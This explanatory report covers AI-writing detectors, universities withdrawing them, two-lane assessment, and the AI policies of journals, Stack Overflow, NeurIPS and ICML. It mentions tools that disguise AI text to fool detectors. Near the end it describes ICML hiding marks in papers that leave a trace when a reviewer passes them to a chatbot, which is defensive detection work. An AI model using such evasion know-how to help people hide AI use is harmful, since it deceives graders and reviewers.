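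Detection results can also vary with the age and field of the writing, and nobody can be sure why. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, a study of 642 published abstracts, Pangram flagged none of those from 2013 to 2015 but 14.9% of those from 2023 to 2025. Among the recent abstracts, it flagged 2% in chemistry and 27% in theology. Perhaps theologians use chatbots more than chemists do, or perhaps recent writing in theology looks more like AI output.

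Finally, some of the researchers have ties to companies with an interest in the results. One of Desai's co-authors works at Pangram Labs, which also gave the abstracts study free use of its software. *Style as a Confound* has an author who works at Wordvice. In *The Problem with AI Detector Companies*, the journalist Tim Requarth criticises a widely reported study of AI use in American newspapers because four of its authors were Pangram employees and it used Pangram's detector.

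These ties are a reason to want replication, but they probably do not explain Pangram's good results. Jabarian and Imas, who declared no conflicts of interest and were funded by the University of Chicago and a Google research programme, ranked Pangram first. The abstracts study, which had Pangram's help, is among the studies most critical of detectors.

### Writing that is partly AI

Many rules allow a writer to use AI for editing but not for drafting. Some conferences, for example, let reviewers use AI to improve the grammar and flow of a peer review as long as the judgments are their own. Detectors are much worse at telling AI-edited text from AI-drafted text than at telling unaided writing from a chatbot's.

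Saha and colleagues had AI models polish human reviews. They told the models to preserve the meaning and technical content, and they discarded any result more than 25% longer than the original. The detector Pangram still labelled 3.1% of the polished reviews "AI", and another detector, GPTZero, labelled 3.4%. The researchers checked these reviews by hand and found no new technical content that would justify the label. Pangram's error rate ranged from 0.5% for reviews polished by GPT-5 to 5.5% for those polished by a model from Alibaba's Qwen family.

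A 3% error rate can undermine a rule that bans AI writing but allows AI polishing, if many people use AI to polish. Suppose a conference receives 10,000 reviews. AI wrote 200 of them, reviewers used AI to polish 5,000, and the other 4,800 had no AI help. At the rates Saha and colleagues measured, Pangram would label 197 of the AI-written reviews, 155 of the polished ones and none of the rest as "AI". Only 56% of the reviews it flagged would be AI-written.

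A complete ban on AI would remove this injustice, because the polished reviews would then break the rule too. But many violations would go undetected. Pangram labelled 74.7% of the polished reviews "human". GPTZero missed only 10.5%, but it also flagged some reviews written without AI help.

The abstracts study found far higher flag rates for AI editing. After an AI model refined the abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% of the older ones and 80% of the newer ones, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. The researchers present this editing as a stand-in for help that university guidelines allow, but their prompt asked the model to improve the prose, make it sound more human and change at least something. Many universities would call that rewriting. The figures are therefore a poor guide to what happens to a student who corrects grammar. Saha and colleagues found no comparable problem with edits like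 those the grammar checker Grammarly makes.

Writers may also break the rule by accident. When Saha and colleagues asked models to polish reviews, but attached the paper under review or left out the instruction to preserve content, the models often added points of their own. Pangram labelled about a fifth of such reviews "AI". The detector cannot tell a reviewer who broke the rule this way from one who never read the paper.

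Nobody has settled how much AI editing makes a human text AI-written. The benchmarks that Desai and colleagues used count a human text as AI prose if it has passed through a language model at all, and in one set the lightest edits changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only once the editing exceeds a certain amount. Because the two definitions give the same document different labels, the researchers did not score Pangram on these texts. Better software cannot resolve this, because the rule-maker has to decide where editing ends and drafting begins.

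Some progress is possible on the related question of whether the ideas in a text came from a person. Desai and colleagues asked general-purpose models to judge ideas and prose separately. Their test included stories that people had written in their own words from a model's ideas. Claude Fable 5.2 attributed the ideas correctly in 98% of these stories, so a borrowed outline may be easier to detect than it seems. But the sample was small and limited to fiction, and the other general-purpose models scored between 30% and 80%. It is too early to base an accusation on such a judgment, especially in a subject where every competent essay makes much the same points.

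Document length also matters. Pangram analyses long texts in separate windows, and most of the peer reviews fit in one. If errors in different windows were independent, a long paper only polished with AI would be very unlikely to have most of its windows flagged. But Saha and colleagues warn that one author's style may cause the same error in many windows. Their 3% figure therefore cannot be applied directly to a dissertation.

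### Which claims of infeasibility still hold

According to TEQSA's guidance, detecting AI use with certainty is all but impossible, which is still literally true. At a false positive rate of 0.03%, the highest consistent with Desai and colleagues' result, a detector would wrongly flag 300 of every million human-written essays. The students who wrote them would receive the same detector score as students who had cheated.

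General-purpose models can at least give reasons for a verdict and quote the passages they rely on, which gives an accused student something to answer. But the reasons are not always good. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes cited a date from before the era of chatbots as proof that a text was human-written. Its accuracy on texts with human ideas and AI prose was 80% overall, but only 35% when it gave this reason.

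Deliberate evasion also remains a problem. Software sold for disguising AI text barely affected Pangram in Jabarian and Imas's 2025 test. In the 2026 study, however, Pangram missed more than 96% of the AI-rewritten abstracts after similar treatment. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, tested Pangram in June 2026 and found it fairly reliable overall but possible to fool. Indicator recommended treating a detector as one part of a wider investigation.

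If a student submits an English essay exactly as a chatbot wrote it from a simple prompt, the best detectors will nearly always identify it, and they very rarely flag work written without AI. The broad claim that nobody can tell a chatbot's essay from a person's is therefore out of date. A rule-maker who dropped a ban in 2023 because detectors could not do this would need a different reason not to restore it today. Detectors are much less useful for enforcing rules that allow editing with AI, because the people most likely to be falsely flagged are those who used AI as the rule permits.

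## Why did universities and schools abandon detectors, and did their bans end?

Universities kept withdrawing AI detectors in 2025 and 2026, even as the best commercial products became good at identifying text copied straight from a chatbot. Most of these universities dropped the software but kept their rules against unauthorised AI use. Universities that lifted a ban usually did so for work students do at home and kept it for supervised work.

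### The withdrawals

Turnitin, whose software checks student work for plagiarism, added an AI detector in April 2023. *Turnitin user agreement changes postponed after Higher Education sector backlash* (Carrillo, 2026) reports that Turnitin serves more than 71 million students and that, by one estimate, 98% of UK universities use it. A university that already paid for the plagiarism checker could therefore get an AI detector without comparing rival products.

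Vanderbilt University in Tennessee switched the detector off that August. The university had run 75,000 papers through Turnitin in 2022, so a false positive rate of 1% would have meant about 750 papers wrongly flagged. Vanderbilt also objected that Turnitin didn't explain in detail how the detector identified AI writing.

The University of Waterloo in Canada also stopped using Turnitin's AI detector in September 2025. Its notice, *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025), reports that the university's own tests found no clear advantage in using the tool, which more than once scored human writing as 100% AI-generated. The university also cited bias against students whose first language is not English, and the cost of a product priced in US dollars.

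Waterloo then concluded that no product on the market could effectively identify AI text. Two of the three studies it cited on reliability date from 2023, and the tests that Jabarian and Imas published in 2025 contradict such a broad claim. But they did not test Turnitin, the detector Waterloo was paying for, so the university may well have been right about that product.

Curtin University in Western Australia switched off Turnitin's detector in January 2026, and Washington State University cancelled its contract a month later. In June, *SA universities move beyond AI detection tools* (Mashabane, 2026) covered nine South African universities. Some had dropped their detectors, one had never adopted any, and many said a detector's result could not be conclusive evidence of misconduct.

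Singapore's universities also moved away from detectors in August. Nanyang Technological University (NTU) will stop using a "fundamentally unreliable" detector from 2027, according to CNA's *NTU to stop using 'fundamentally unreliable' AI detector from 2027* (2026). Ten days later, CNA's *SUSS drops AI detector as more Singapore universities question reliability* (2026) reported that the Singapore University of Social Sciences had dropped its detector. Of the country's six autonomous universities, three others use no detector, and only Singapore Management University plans to keep one.

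### Washington State's figures

Washington State University gave an unusually detailed account of its reasons. In a memo to instructors dated 11 February 2026, *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*, vice provost Davis (2026) wrote that the university had used Turnitin to analyse 148,547 assessments in the fall term of 2024. He reported that Turnitin claimed a false positive rate of 1–2%, and calculated that even at 1% the detector had probably flagged almost 1,485 assessments wrongly.

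That number is an estimate, not a count of students who were accused. It is also slightly too high for a 1% rate, because only human-written work can produce a false positive. If a fifth of the assessments were AI-written, the estimate would fall to about 1,190. The choice of detector matters much more. At 0.03%, the highest false positive rate consistent with Desai and colleagues' results for Pangram, 148,547 human-written assessments would produce about 45 false flags. Davis's arithmetic is therefore a good argument against a detector with a 1% false positive rate, but not against every detector.

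Davis also reported that between 2023 and 2025, its hearing boards found students "not responsible" in 33% of cases about inappropriate AI use because the accuser had submitted a detector's result with no other evidence. The boards lacked proof either way, and some of these students may have used AI.

Instructors were bringing accusations that could not succeed, because university policy already barred cases based on a detector alone. Better training might have prevented many of these accusations, but a percentage beside every essay makes it tempting to skip the rest of the investigation. Even an accusation that fails can harm a student, and Davis wrote that hearing boards were seeing growing distress and anger over false positives.

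His third reason was that Turnitin showed its AI report only to instructors, so a student could not see a problem and explain it before the instructor became suspicious. He also raised privacy law, mentioned software that disguises AI text, and listed six other research universities that had barred the detector from misconduct cases. He did not recommend that instructors rely on their own judgment instead, noting that even people who use AI regularly and are good at recognising its writing can wrongly flag 4% or more of human texts. An instructor who replaces a detector with intuition could suspect more innocent students.

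Some faculty members objected. A post in the WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* pointed out that much of Davis's case concerned a use of the detector that the university already prohibited. Some instructors had used a flag only as a reason to compare an essay with the student's earlier work. The post also asked how the university had measured student distress and how it would help online and writing-heavy courses, which cannot easily move to supervised exams. A reply conceded that instructors would benefit from more tools for judging when AI use is appropriate, and explained that the university cancelled mid-term because the subscription was due for renewal then.

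### Bans without detectors

Washington State instructors can still bring misconduct cases over AI use, but they need evidence other than a detector's result. Waterloo continued to say that detecting prohibited use was important, although it advised staff to spend their time on education and redesigning assessments.

Universities can sometimes prove a violation without a detector. In 2025, NTU gave three students zero for an assignment after finding references and statistics that did not exist. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Punished over alleged use of AI, students at S’pore varsity cry foul* (2025), the university said two of them had admitted using generative AI. The third had not realised that a platform they used was an AI tool. In *Guidelines for Institutes of Higher Learning on Use of AI-writing Detection Tools* (2026), Singapore's Ministry of Education told parliament that educators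 who suspect misconduct talk to the student and, where necessary, ask for drafts or earlier work. The ministry said detection scores alone do not determine guilt.

This kind of enforcement mostly catches careless students. A student who checks every reference and can explain the essay leaves an investigator little evidence. In a test published in 2024, University of Reading researchers submitted answers written by ChatGPT in five undergraduate modules. Markers failed to detect 94% of them, and the AI answers scored on average half a grade higher than real students' work.

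*The Perfect Storm*, a 2026 report by the UK's Quality Assurance Agency (QAA), which reviews standards at universities, describes what students said in focus groups. Some complained that classmates broke the rules and rarely faced a penalty, because misuse was so hard to prove. Others feared being falsely accused, and some knew people who added deliberate mistakes to their work to make it look human. The students had volunteered, so their accounts don't measure how common any of this is, but they suggest that a ban can lose much of its authority even while it formally remains in place.

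A complete ban would also now prohibit something almost every student does. In a 2026 survey of UK students, cited in the House of Lords Library's *Is AI weakening the value of a university degree?* (2026), 94% said they had used AI to help with assessed work, but only 12% said they had used AI-generated text directly. Many universities have responded by mixing assessments that allow AI with others that forbid it.

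### Two lanes

The University of Sydney has gone further and divided its assessment into two lanes. Students work under supervision in the secure lane, where staff can bar AI, and unsupervised in the open lane, where they may use it. This combines two of the three options in guidance from TEQSA, the Australian regulator: supervising students and permitting AI. The third, setting tasks in which AI use does not affect what a student must demonstrate, is harder to apply to an ordinary essay.

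Sydney's open lane reflects Lodge and colleagues' argument in that guidance that, in most cases, allowing any AI use in a task effectively permits it for the whole task. Suppose a lecturer lets students use a chatbot to correct grammar but not to write paragraphs. A student who has opened a chatbot to fix a sentence can also ask it for the next paragraph, unobserved. If the lecturer later finds signs of AI in the essay, the student can say that they came from the grammar check. Under a complete ban, the same signs would have been evidence of a violation.

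In April 2023, the law school at the University of California, Berkeley adopted a policy that allowed AI for research and for correcting grammar, but banned it in exams and for composing assignments. Staff could enforce the exam rule in the exam room, but for assignments written at home they had to rely largely on students' honesty.

The argument goes too far for essays that a student copies whole from a chatbot. Saha and colleagues found that Pangram rarely confuses such text with human writing that AI has only polished. A university could use a detector like that to tell the two apart, at least when nobody is trying to fool it. It would be unreliable for anything in between, such as a chatbot's draft that a student has reworked, and a student who wants to cheat can work that way.

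A limit on AI use still guides students who want to follow it, even if nobody can enforce it. But essays usually count towards a degree, so students who respect the limit compete for marks with students who don't. An unenforceable limit makes more sense as study advice, or for work that doesn't count towards a grade, than as a rule that fair grading depends on.

How much of the degree should be in the secure lane? Lodge and colleagues describe three patterns that Australian institutions have adopted:

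- **At least one secure task in every unit.** Staff can introduce this quickly, and employers can easily understand it. But it requires a large number of supervised tasks, and every course coordinator must know how to run one securely.
- **Secure tasks at chosen points across a whole degree.** This needs fewer supervised tasks and can test how students combine what they learned in different units. It takes much more coordination, and it suits a fixed programme better than one in which students choose most of their courses.
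- **A mixture,** in which staff coordinate secure tasks across some groups of units and leave the rest to secure their own.

In the first pattern, a student must complete the secure task satisfactorily to pass the unit. Without that condition, a student could still pass because of AI-written coursework. Suppose coursework counts for 60% of the mark and a supervised exam for 40%. A student who scores 80% on AI-written coursework and 10% in the exam averages 52%, which is enough if the pass mark is 50%. If the student must also pass the exam, they fail the unit.

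### England's regulator

England's higher education regulator, the Office for Students (OfS), has reached much the same position. Between June and September 2026, it worked with Advance HE, a body that supports teaching and leadership in higher education, to study universities' responses to AI. The OfS's *Making AI work for students* (2026) draws on conversations with more than 300 students and staff. McVitty (2026) reports in *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector for AI* that the participants came from at least 127 institutions and included 91 students or student representatives.

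The study found that students can often use AI to do well on unsupervised assessments without the knowledge those assessments are meant to test. It found detectors inconsistent and unreliable. It also found that universities usually cannot prove whether a student has followed their AI policy. This limit would still matter if detectors improved further, because many policies permit some AI use.

Interviews and round tables are a good way to find out what staff and students are struggling with, but they cannot show how often students cheat. McVitty found the conclusions fairly obvious and wanted more about how universities could make the changes, since most have no plan to follow and little money to invest.

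The Office for Students (OfS) concluded that secure assessments, designed to prevent AI use, will often be the most effective. It urged universities to consider returning to in-person and closed-book exams, according to Times Higher Education's *OfS pushes in-person exams to ‘protect sector’s reputation’* (2026), but it has not ordered them to do so. *Making AI work for students* (Fleming and Harrison-Graves, 2026), a blog post on the study by the OfS's director of strategy and Advance HE's deputy chief executive, says that heavy-handed intervention could hold back innovation. However, the guidance carries more weight than ordinary advice because it concerns conditions that a university must meet to stay on the regulator's register. The OfS's *Artificial intelligence in higher education* (2026) presents it as a response to universities that wanted to know how those conditions apply to AI.

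Fleming and Harrison-Graves praised the University of Bath, which has adopted its own two-lane model. Bath still bans AI in some assessments, but only those held in closed settings where staff can enforce the ban. Every other assessment must assume that students will use AI, so Bath has no category for unsupervised work in which students promise not to use it.

Few universities have put two-lane models into practice. In the QAA's reviews, these models were more often planned than established. Individual lecturers have made many of the changes, so students on the same degree can face different AI rules from one module to the next.

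### The cost of supervision

Supervised assessment takes a lot of space and staff time. Staff in the QAA's discussions worried about finding rooms large enough for in-person exams and about the time needed for vivas, which are oral examinations of a student's work. In a course of 300 students, for example, 15-minute vivas with two examiners would take 150 staff hours. Marking an essay from each student, at 20 minutes an essay, would take 100. Adding vivas to the essays would therefore raise the total from 100 hours to 250, not including the time needed to arrange rooms and a second sitting for students who were ill.

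Asking for drafts and notes is another option, but staff must then read them. Some students told the QAA that such checks felt more like a test of whether they had cheated than a chance to show what they had learned. Oral exams can also disadvantage some disabled students, so replacing a biased detector with an inaccessible exam would still be unfair, though to different students.

In-person exams also face educational objections. In Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026), a provost argues that these exams test students' skills poorly. A student who writes for two hours without sources cannot show that they can plan and revise a long piece of research. Lodge and colleagues also warn against relying too heavily on exams to assess complex abilities.

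These objections apply most strongly to a return to exams alone. Rust (2026), in *Don't throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater*, argues that universities can protect the integrity of assessment without scrapping coursework or returning to traditional exams. For example, a student might write a long project at home and then answer questions about it in person. Spreading secure tasks across a degree would also limit the cost, but some courses would then have none.

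In-person exams are harder to arrange for fully online courses, because students may live far from any exam room. This is partly why some Washington State instructors wanted to keep the detector.

### A detector as one piece of evidence

SMU still uses AI detectors and has no plans to stop. According to SMU, Michelle Lee, its associate provost for undergraduate education, described them as "one input among several" and never the sole basis for a finding. She also thinks well-designed assessments protect integrity better than any attempt to detect AI afterwards.

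Used this way, a detector can save a lot of time. In the 300-student course, suppose that 60 students submit AI-written essays and the detector catches 90% of them, with a false positive rate of 1%. It would flag about 56 students, two or three of them innocent. Interviewing only those students would take 28 staff hours instead of 150. The detector would miss six students who used AI, but the other 54 would have to explain essays they did not write.

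The saving depends on the interviewer being willing to believe the student, and on an innocent student being able to show an understanding of the essay. The course must also ban AI in the task, because otherwise many flagged students may only have used it in ways the lecturer allowed. Even with good evidence, a case takes effort. One member of staff told the QAA that proving AI misconduct was still just about possible but took enormous amounts of time.

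Students benefit from deterrence as well as from protection against false accusations. Students in the QAA's groups wanted clear permissions and better training, but they also wanted universities to stop people from getting away with cheating. If a university switches off its detector and puts nothing in its place, honest students may gain little.

The best argument against keeping detectors comes from Washington State, where a third of AI cases failed because instructors relied on a detector alone, even though a rule prohibited it. A university that wants to keep a detector could require an interview before anyone files a charge and use a product it has tested on its own students' writing. If it cannot hold the interviews, it is probably better off without the detector.

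### School bans

Schools have more control over the devices in their classrooms, so some have blocked chatbots instead of trying to detect their output. New York City's education department blocked ChatGPT on school networks and devices in January 2023, citing harm to learning and concerns about safety and accuracy. The block could work on a school laptop but not on a pupil's own phone or home computer.

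The city abandoned its block in May 2023. The schools chancellor, David Banks, said the first reaction had overlooked AI's potential to help students and teachers, and that students would work in a world where they needed to understand it. He did not say the block had failed. The block's obvious limits may have made it easier to abandon, but his stated reasons are enough to explain the decision.

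In September 2026 New York City brought back a ban, announcing a one-year moratorium on generative AI tools for pupils from preschool through eighth grade (about age 13 or 14). It allowed limited use in high school. According to Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026), officials said they were disabling AI features in 38 software programs already used in city schools, but did not name the programs. It was unclear how the city would enforce the guidelines or decide how much AI was acceptable in a product. Officials had also admitted having little hard data on how much AI schools were using.

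New York can enforce much of this ban without a text detector. It decides which software its schools use, so it can check a list of products instead of millions of pieces of homework. It will have to keep checking beyond those 38 programs, since a supplier can add a chatbot in a routine update. But the city cannot see whether a 12-year-old asks a chatbot for help at home.

The new ban did not depend on better detection of AI-written work. The city announced it together with limits on screen time for younger children, which suggests that officials had changed their minds about what young pupils should use in class.

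The Los Angeles school district also changed its approach to chatbots even though its block worked. It blocked ChatGPT on its network and devices in December 2022 while it assessed the risks and benefits. In March 2024 it launched its own chatbot for students, called Ed, but shelved it within months after the company that built it ran into financial trouble.

### Was failed detection the cause?

Some universities dropped Turnitin because it planned new licence terms that would let it use student submissions to train AI services, not because of its accuracy. Turnitin has postponed the terms until at least September 2027, and it denied the accusations against it, according to Times Higher Education's *Southampton dumps Turnitin over use of students’ work to train AI* (2026). The University of Southampton's *Announcement of moving away from Turnitin* states that the university will not renew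 its contract after the 2026–27 academic year because Turnitin still intends to revisit the change.

Other universities besides Southampton have reconsidered their use of Turnitin. Times Higher Education's *UCL rethinks Turnitin use amid AI training concerns* (2026) lists University College London among the UK universities reviewing their relationship with the company. In the United States, Arcadia University let its AI detection contract lapse on legal advice because the terms had changed, according to its *Turnitin AI Writing Detection* (2026). These universities might have made the same decisions even if the detector had made no errors, so counting every withdrawal as a result of failed detection exaggerates the effect of that failure.

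Failed detection explains the decisions at Waterloo and Washington State much better. Both universities cited evidence of errors or failed cases that they had before they acted. Cost mattered at Waterloo, and the renewal date explains Washington State's timing, but neither factor seems sufficient alone, since both universities might have kept paying for a tool they trusted. NTU also blamed unreliability. Waterloo and Washington State kept their bans after giving up a detector, and NTU plans to do the same, so failed detection did not lead to accommodation at any of the three.

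The two-lane universities ended their bans on AI, at least for unsupervised work. They may have done so to prepare students for jobs that involve AI. Davis cited this aim in the same memo that cancelled Washington State's detector, and students in the OfS study wanted AI skills for such jobs. But a university with only that aim would decide where to allow AI subject by subject, according to what graduates need. Sydney and Bath allow it wherever they cannot supervise the work, which fits better with the explanation that they could not check for AI use.

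None of the universities described here has restored its ban on AI in unsupervised work as detectors have improved, and two in Singapore moved further away from detectors in August 2026. This suggests that failed detection isn't the whole explanation. Detectors may still have the poor reputation they gained in 2023, even though the evidence no longer supports it. Universities may also now want to allow some AI use, and detectors are still poor at distinguishing permitted use from forbidden use. To restore the ban, a university would have to forbid AI editing too, when 94% of UK students say they use AI for assessed work.

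## Why did some publishers, conferences and online communities tighten their bans?

Several universities switched off their AI detectors in 2026. That same year, the organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, used a detector to reject 178 papers. Other conferences, preprint servers and online communities have also kept or strengthened limits on AI writing. By contrast, the journal *Science* allowed AI-written text less than ten months after banning it.

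### Why *Science* lifted its ban

Holden Thorp, editor-in-chief of the *Science* journals, announced the ban on 26 January 2023, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *ChatGPT can’t be an author, scientific journal editors and publishers say*. Authors already had to certify that their work was original, but Thorp made it explicit that they could not use AI-generated text, figures or images, and that a violation would count as scientific misconduct.

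Thorp had reason to expect the ban would be hard to enforce. In a passage quoted by Simanaitis (2023), he cited a study in which academic reviewers caught only 63% of the abstracts ChatGPT had written. He presented this as a danger to the scientific literature and therefore a reason for a clear rule.

That November the journals reversed the ban. Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers* (2023) reports that authors could now use AI to help write a paper if they disclosed that use and the full prompt. Thorp and his executive editor, Valda Vinson, gave two reasons, neither of which concerned detection. They said they had started with a very restrictive rule while they waited to see which uses scientists would accept, and they pointed to new policies from several associations of journal editors.

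The bans that *Science* kept also suggest that failed detection was not why it relaxed the others. Reviewers still could not use AI, because it might breach a manuscript's confidentiality. Editors cannot see whether a reviewer has pasted a manuscript into a chatbot, so if the journals had been dropping rules they could not check, they would probably have dropped this one too.

*Science* has since relaxed its rule further, and its journals no longer require authors to declare AI tools that only correct or polish language (MIT Communication Lab, 2023, updated November 2026). Most large publishers now permit AI writing if authors disclose it.

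A selective journal can rely on close reading. In *First Editorial of 2026*, Phelan (2026) summarises Thorp's argument that the *Science* journals are less exposed to careless AI-written papers because they are a small group and can put more human effort into each paper. Sites and conferences that depend on volunteers have much less time for each submission.

### The Stack Overflow strike

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, banned ChatGPT answers in December 2022, within days of the chatbot's release. Its volunteer moderators wrote that too many of the answers were wrong, according to Vice's *Stack Overflow Bans ChatGPT For Constantly Giving Wrong Answers*. Users were posting thousands of ChatGPT answers, and spotting the mistakes often required knowledge of the subject. ITPro's *Stack Overflow temporarily bans ChatGPT from platform* quotes the moderators as saying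 this had "effectively swamped" the volunteers who check quality.

The company behind the site lost confidence in how the ban was enforced. On 29 May 2023 it privately told moderators across its network of sites to stop using AI detectors and to stop suspending people for AI-generated posts. The instructions, which Stack Exchange (2023) later published, included results from the company's own test, in which detectors wrongly flagged 32% of posts written before ChatGPT. Requiring two detectors to agree lowered the rate to about 12%, which was still far too high. If one post in ten were AI-written and the pair caught every one, more than half of the posts it flagged would be human-written.

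The company also compared suspensions with how much people in each country used the site. Users in Pakistan received 3.6 times as many suspensions for AI use as their participation would predict, and users in the United States received 0.6 times as many. The company blamed detector bias against people who write English as a second language. One commenter objected that people in some countries might simply use ChatGPT more, and the suspension figures are consistent with either explanation.

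From then on, moderators could act only if a user freely admitted to using AI or left an effective admission in the post, such as a chatbot's remark about its own knowledge cutoff. They could still suspend people for repeatedly posting poor answers. The ban remained, but moderators could no longer enforce it against anyone who took a little care to hide their use of AI.

Many moderators went on strike. IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow* (2023) reports their complaint that the new standard of evidence made it practically impossible to curb AI content. Some also said that detectors had never been their main evidence, so a study of detectors' errors was weak evidence of how accurate moderators' decisions were.

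In August Stack Exchange withdrew the instructions, which a staff member called "obviously flawed", and replaced them with an interim policy. Moderators could now act on one strong sign of AI use or several weak ones, but had to be able to explain the decision if staff asked. The moderators voted to keep the signs secret so that people could not learn to avoid them. The secrecy also prevents outsiders from measuring how often moderators are wrong.

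Failed detection did cause Stack Overflow to pull back from enforcing its ban, since the company tested the detectors first and cited the results. But it kept the ban, and the pullback lasted only about two months. As of July 2026, Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026) still banned all generative AI in posts, even for rewording a person's own answer.

Wikipedia's English edition also relies on people's judgment. In August 2025 its editors allowed administrators to delete a page quickly if it showed that someone had posted a chatbot's output without checking it, for example by citing sources that did not exist. In March 2026 they prohibited using AI to generate or rewrite articles, except for basic copy-editing and translation. Under the guideline, editors need more than style to justify a sanction, because some people naturally write like a chatbot. They also consider whether the text meets Wikipedia's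 ordinary standards and what else the person has been editing.

### A detector decides at NeurIPS

NeurIPS has a separate track for position papers, which argue for a view about the field. In 2026 the track's chairs required authors to write these papers substantially themselves and to use AI only for "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes". Authors had to state how they used AI and confirm that they followed the rule.

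The chairs then ran 969 submissions through the detector Pangram, which splits a paper into windows of about 250 to 350 words and estimates the probability that each one contains AI-generated text. It flags a window if that probability exceeds 0.75, and the paper's score is the percentage of windows flagged (NeurIPS, 2026). More than a quarter of the submissions, 273, scored 100%.

A paper can score 100% when AI wrote only part of it. If Pangram flags a 300-word window, all 300 words count towards the score, even if the author wrote 150 of them. The chairs therefore ran the papers again with windows of about 100 words. They also tried both window lengths, and an even shorter one, on ten papers that ChatGPT had written.

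| Window length | Submissions scoring 90% or more | Submissions scoring 100% | ChatGPT papers scoring 90% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250–350 words | 42.7% | 28.2% | 10 of 10 |
| About 100 words | 12.7% | 2.2% | 7 of 10 |
| About 50 words | not tested | not tested | 0 of 10 |

Shorter windows locate AI text more precisely but give the detector less text to judge at a time. Both effects probably contributed to the fall in the share of submissions scoring 90% or more, from 42.7% to 12.7%. That share fell by 70%, compared with only 30% among the ten ChatGPT test papers. The difference suggests that many submissions mixed human and AI writing, though ten papers are too few to be sure.

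The chairs chose the 100-word windows and accepted that they would miss some AI-written papers. They rejected 178 submissions, or 18.4%:

- 77 because they scored at least 90%
- 79 because they scored at least 80% and there was a further reason for suspicion, such as another rejected paper by one of the authors
- 22 because they scored at least 50% and the authors had either denied using AI or not declared any use

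These authors normally could not appeal. Another 123 submissions scored between 80% and 90% with no other reason for suspicion, and their authors could save them by proving that the work was human. They had to supply a version history showing the paper before and after AI edits, and an analysis showing that the AI had added no new substance.

### Whether the evidence was good enough

One rejected researcher argued that the track's chairs had relied on an uncalibrated tool, one whose scores had no established meaning for papers of this kind. According to PulseAugur's *NeurIPS desk-rejects papers using uncalibrated AI detector*, the researcher ran Pangram on the chairs' own papers and got scores of 24% to 69%. Machine Heart's *When NeurIPS Flags Your Paper as AI‑Generated* describes a wider debate over false positives, circular reasoning and the use of a closed-source product.

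The chairs' scores are weak evidence against the detector, as the researcher partly conceded, because they do not show who wrote the papers. The NeurIPS chairs had run a better test, using papers from before ChatGPT. They scored 159 papers from the 2022 meeting of FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing whose papers resemble position papers, and none scored 50% or more.

That result is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 1.9%. Even at that rate, about 90% of the 178 rejected papers would contain AI writing, and Pangram's record on other human texts suggests the true share is higher. However, the chairs based their decisions on the shorter windows and published this control only for the longer ones.

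The control also does not cover authors who used AI as the rule allowed. To test such uses, the chairs took ten 100-word passages from the FAccT papers and had GPT-5.5 alter them in various ways. Pangram flagged the passages the model had written, but none of those it had only proofread or polished. However, no flags in ten passages is compatible with an error rate of up to 26%. Larger tests, such as the one by Saha and colleagues, found that Pangram does flag some AI-polished text, and heavier editing makes a flag much more likely. An author who asked a chatbot for a heavy edit could easily have believed that the rule allowed it.

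Two of the chairs' criteria also treated some innocent authors more harshly. An author who truthfully reported using no AI faced rejection at a score of 50%, while one who admitted some use was safe up to 80%. If an author's natural style triggered flags, a false rejection of one paper lowered the threshold for the next, even though the second flag might repeat the first mistake.

The chairs anticipated some of these objections. They called their thresholds conservative and acknowledged that there would be borderline cases. Their main argument was that it is unfair to make volunteer reviewers work out whether an author used AI responsibly, because responsible and irresponsible use often look the same. They argued that authors who use AI heavily should instead keep records that prove what they did.

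That is a reasonable rule for future years, but the policy in force when people submitted did not ask for a version history. It also seems hard to defend offering an appeal to the 123 but not to the 178. A high score makes a mistake less likely, but someone wrongly given a high score needs a hearing just as much. The chairs could have let every author submit a version history, and those with nothing to show would have taken up little of their time.

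Alexios Mantzarlis, co-founder of Indicator, told the Reuters Institute that Pangram is probably solid for estimating how much AI text a large collection contains, but that he is "extremely worried" about its use in individual cases. NeurIPS used it for both purposes. The share of papers scoring 100% on the default windows rose from 8.2% in 2025 to 28.2% in 2026. That rise is good evidence that many authors ignored the rule, but the decision against any single author is less secure.

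ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, gives detectors a smaller role. It rejects papers whose authors used AI extensively without disclosing it, but according to *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*, it uses a detector only to help select papers for senior reviewers to examine.

### Reviewers who broke their own promise

In 2025, ICML, a third machine-learning conference, barred its reviewers from using AI. For 2026 it offered a choice of two policies. One prohibited all AI use, and the other let reviewers use AI to understand a paper and polish their reviews, but not to judge the paper. Authors could insist on reviewers who used no AI.

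Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*, explain the choice with two surveys of past reviewers. In the second, about 40% strongly preferred the ban and about 30% strongly preferred limited use. Only 74 of the 500 people contacted replied, so these shares are rough. The organisers also recognised that the permissive policy, by letting reviewers polish their text with AI, makes some detectors useless for finding violations. They admitted that they could not realistically enforce some of its terms, such as a requirement to use chatbots that protect confidential papers.

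ICML's ban was easier to enforce because it now covered only reviewers who had agreed to it. In March 2026 ICML announced that 506 of these reviewers had used AI in 795 reviews, about 1% of all reviews. For every submission, one author had to be nominated as a reviewer, and 398 of the 506 had been nominated this way. ICML rejected the 497 papers for which they had been nominated, about 2% of all submissions.

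*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how ICML's organisers detected chatbot use in reviews without a general text detector. They marked the submitted papers in a way that human readers would not notice but that usually left a recognisable trace in a review if the reviewer gave the paper to a chatbot. A person then checked every flagged review. The organisers estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that they had wrongly flagged even one review.

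This method produces far fewer false accusations than a detector that judges style, because a human reviewer is very unlikely to write the trace by accident. But it can miss many violations. The organisers said it might catch only the most careless reviewers, and the method was public for almost the whole review period, so the 1% figure is a minimum.

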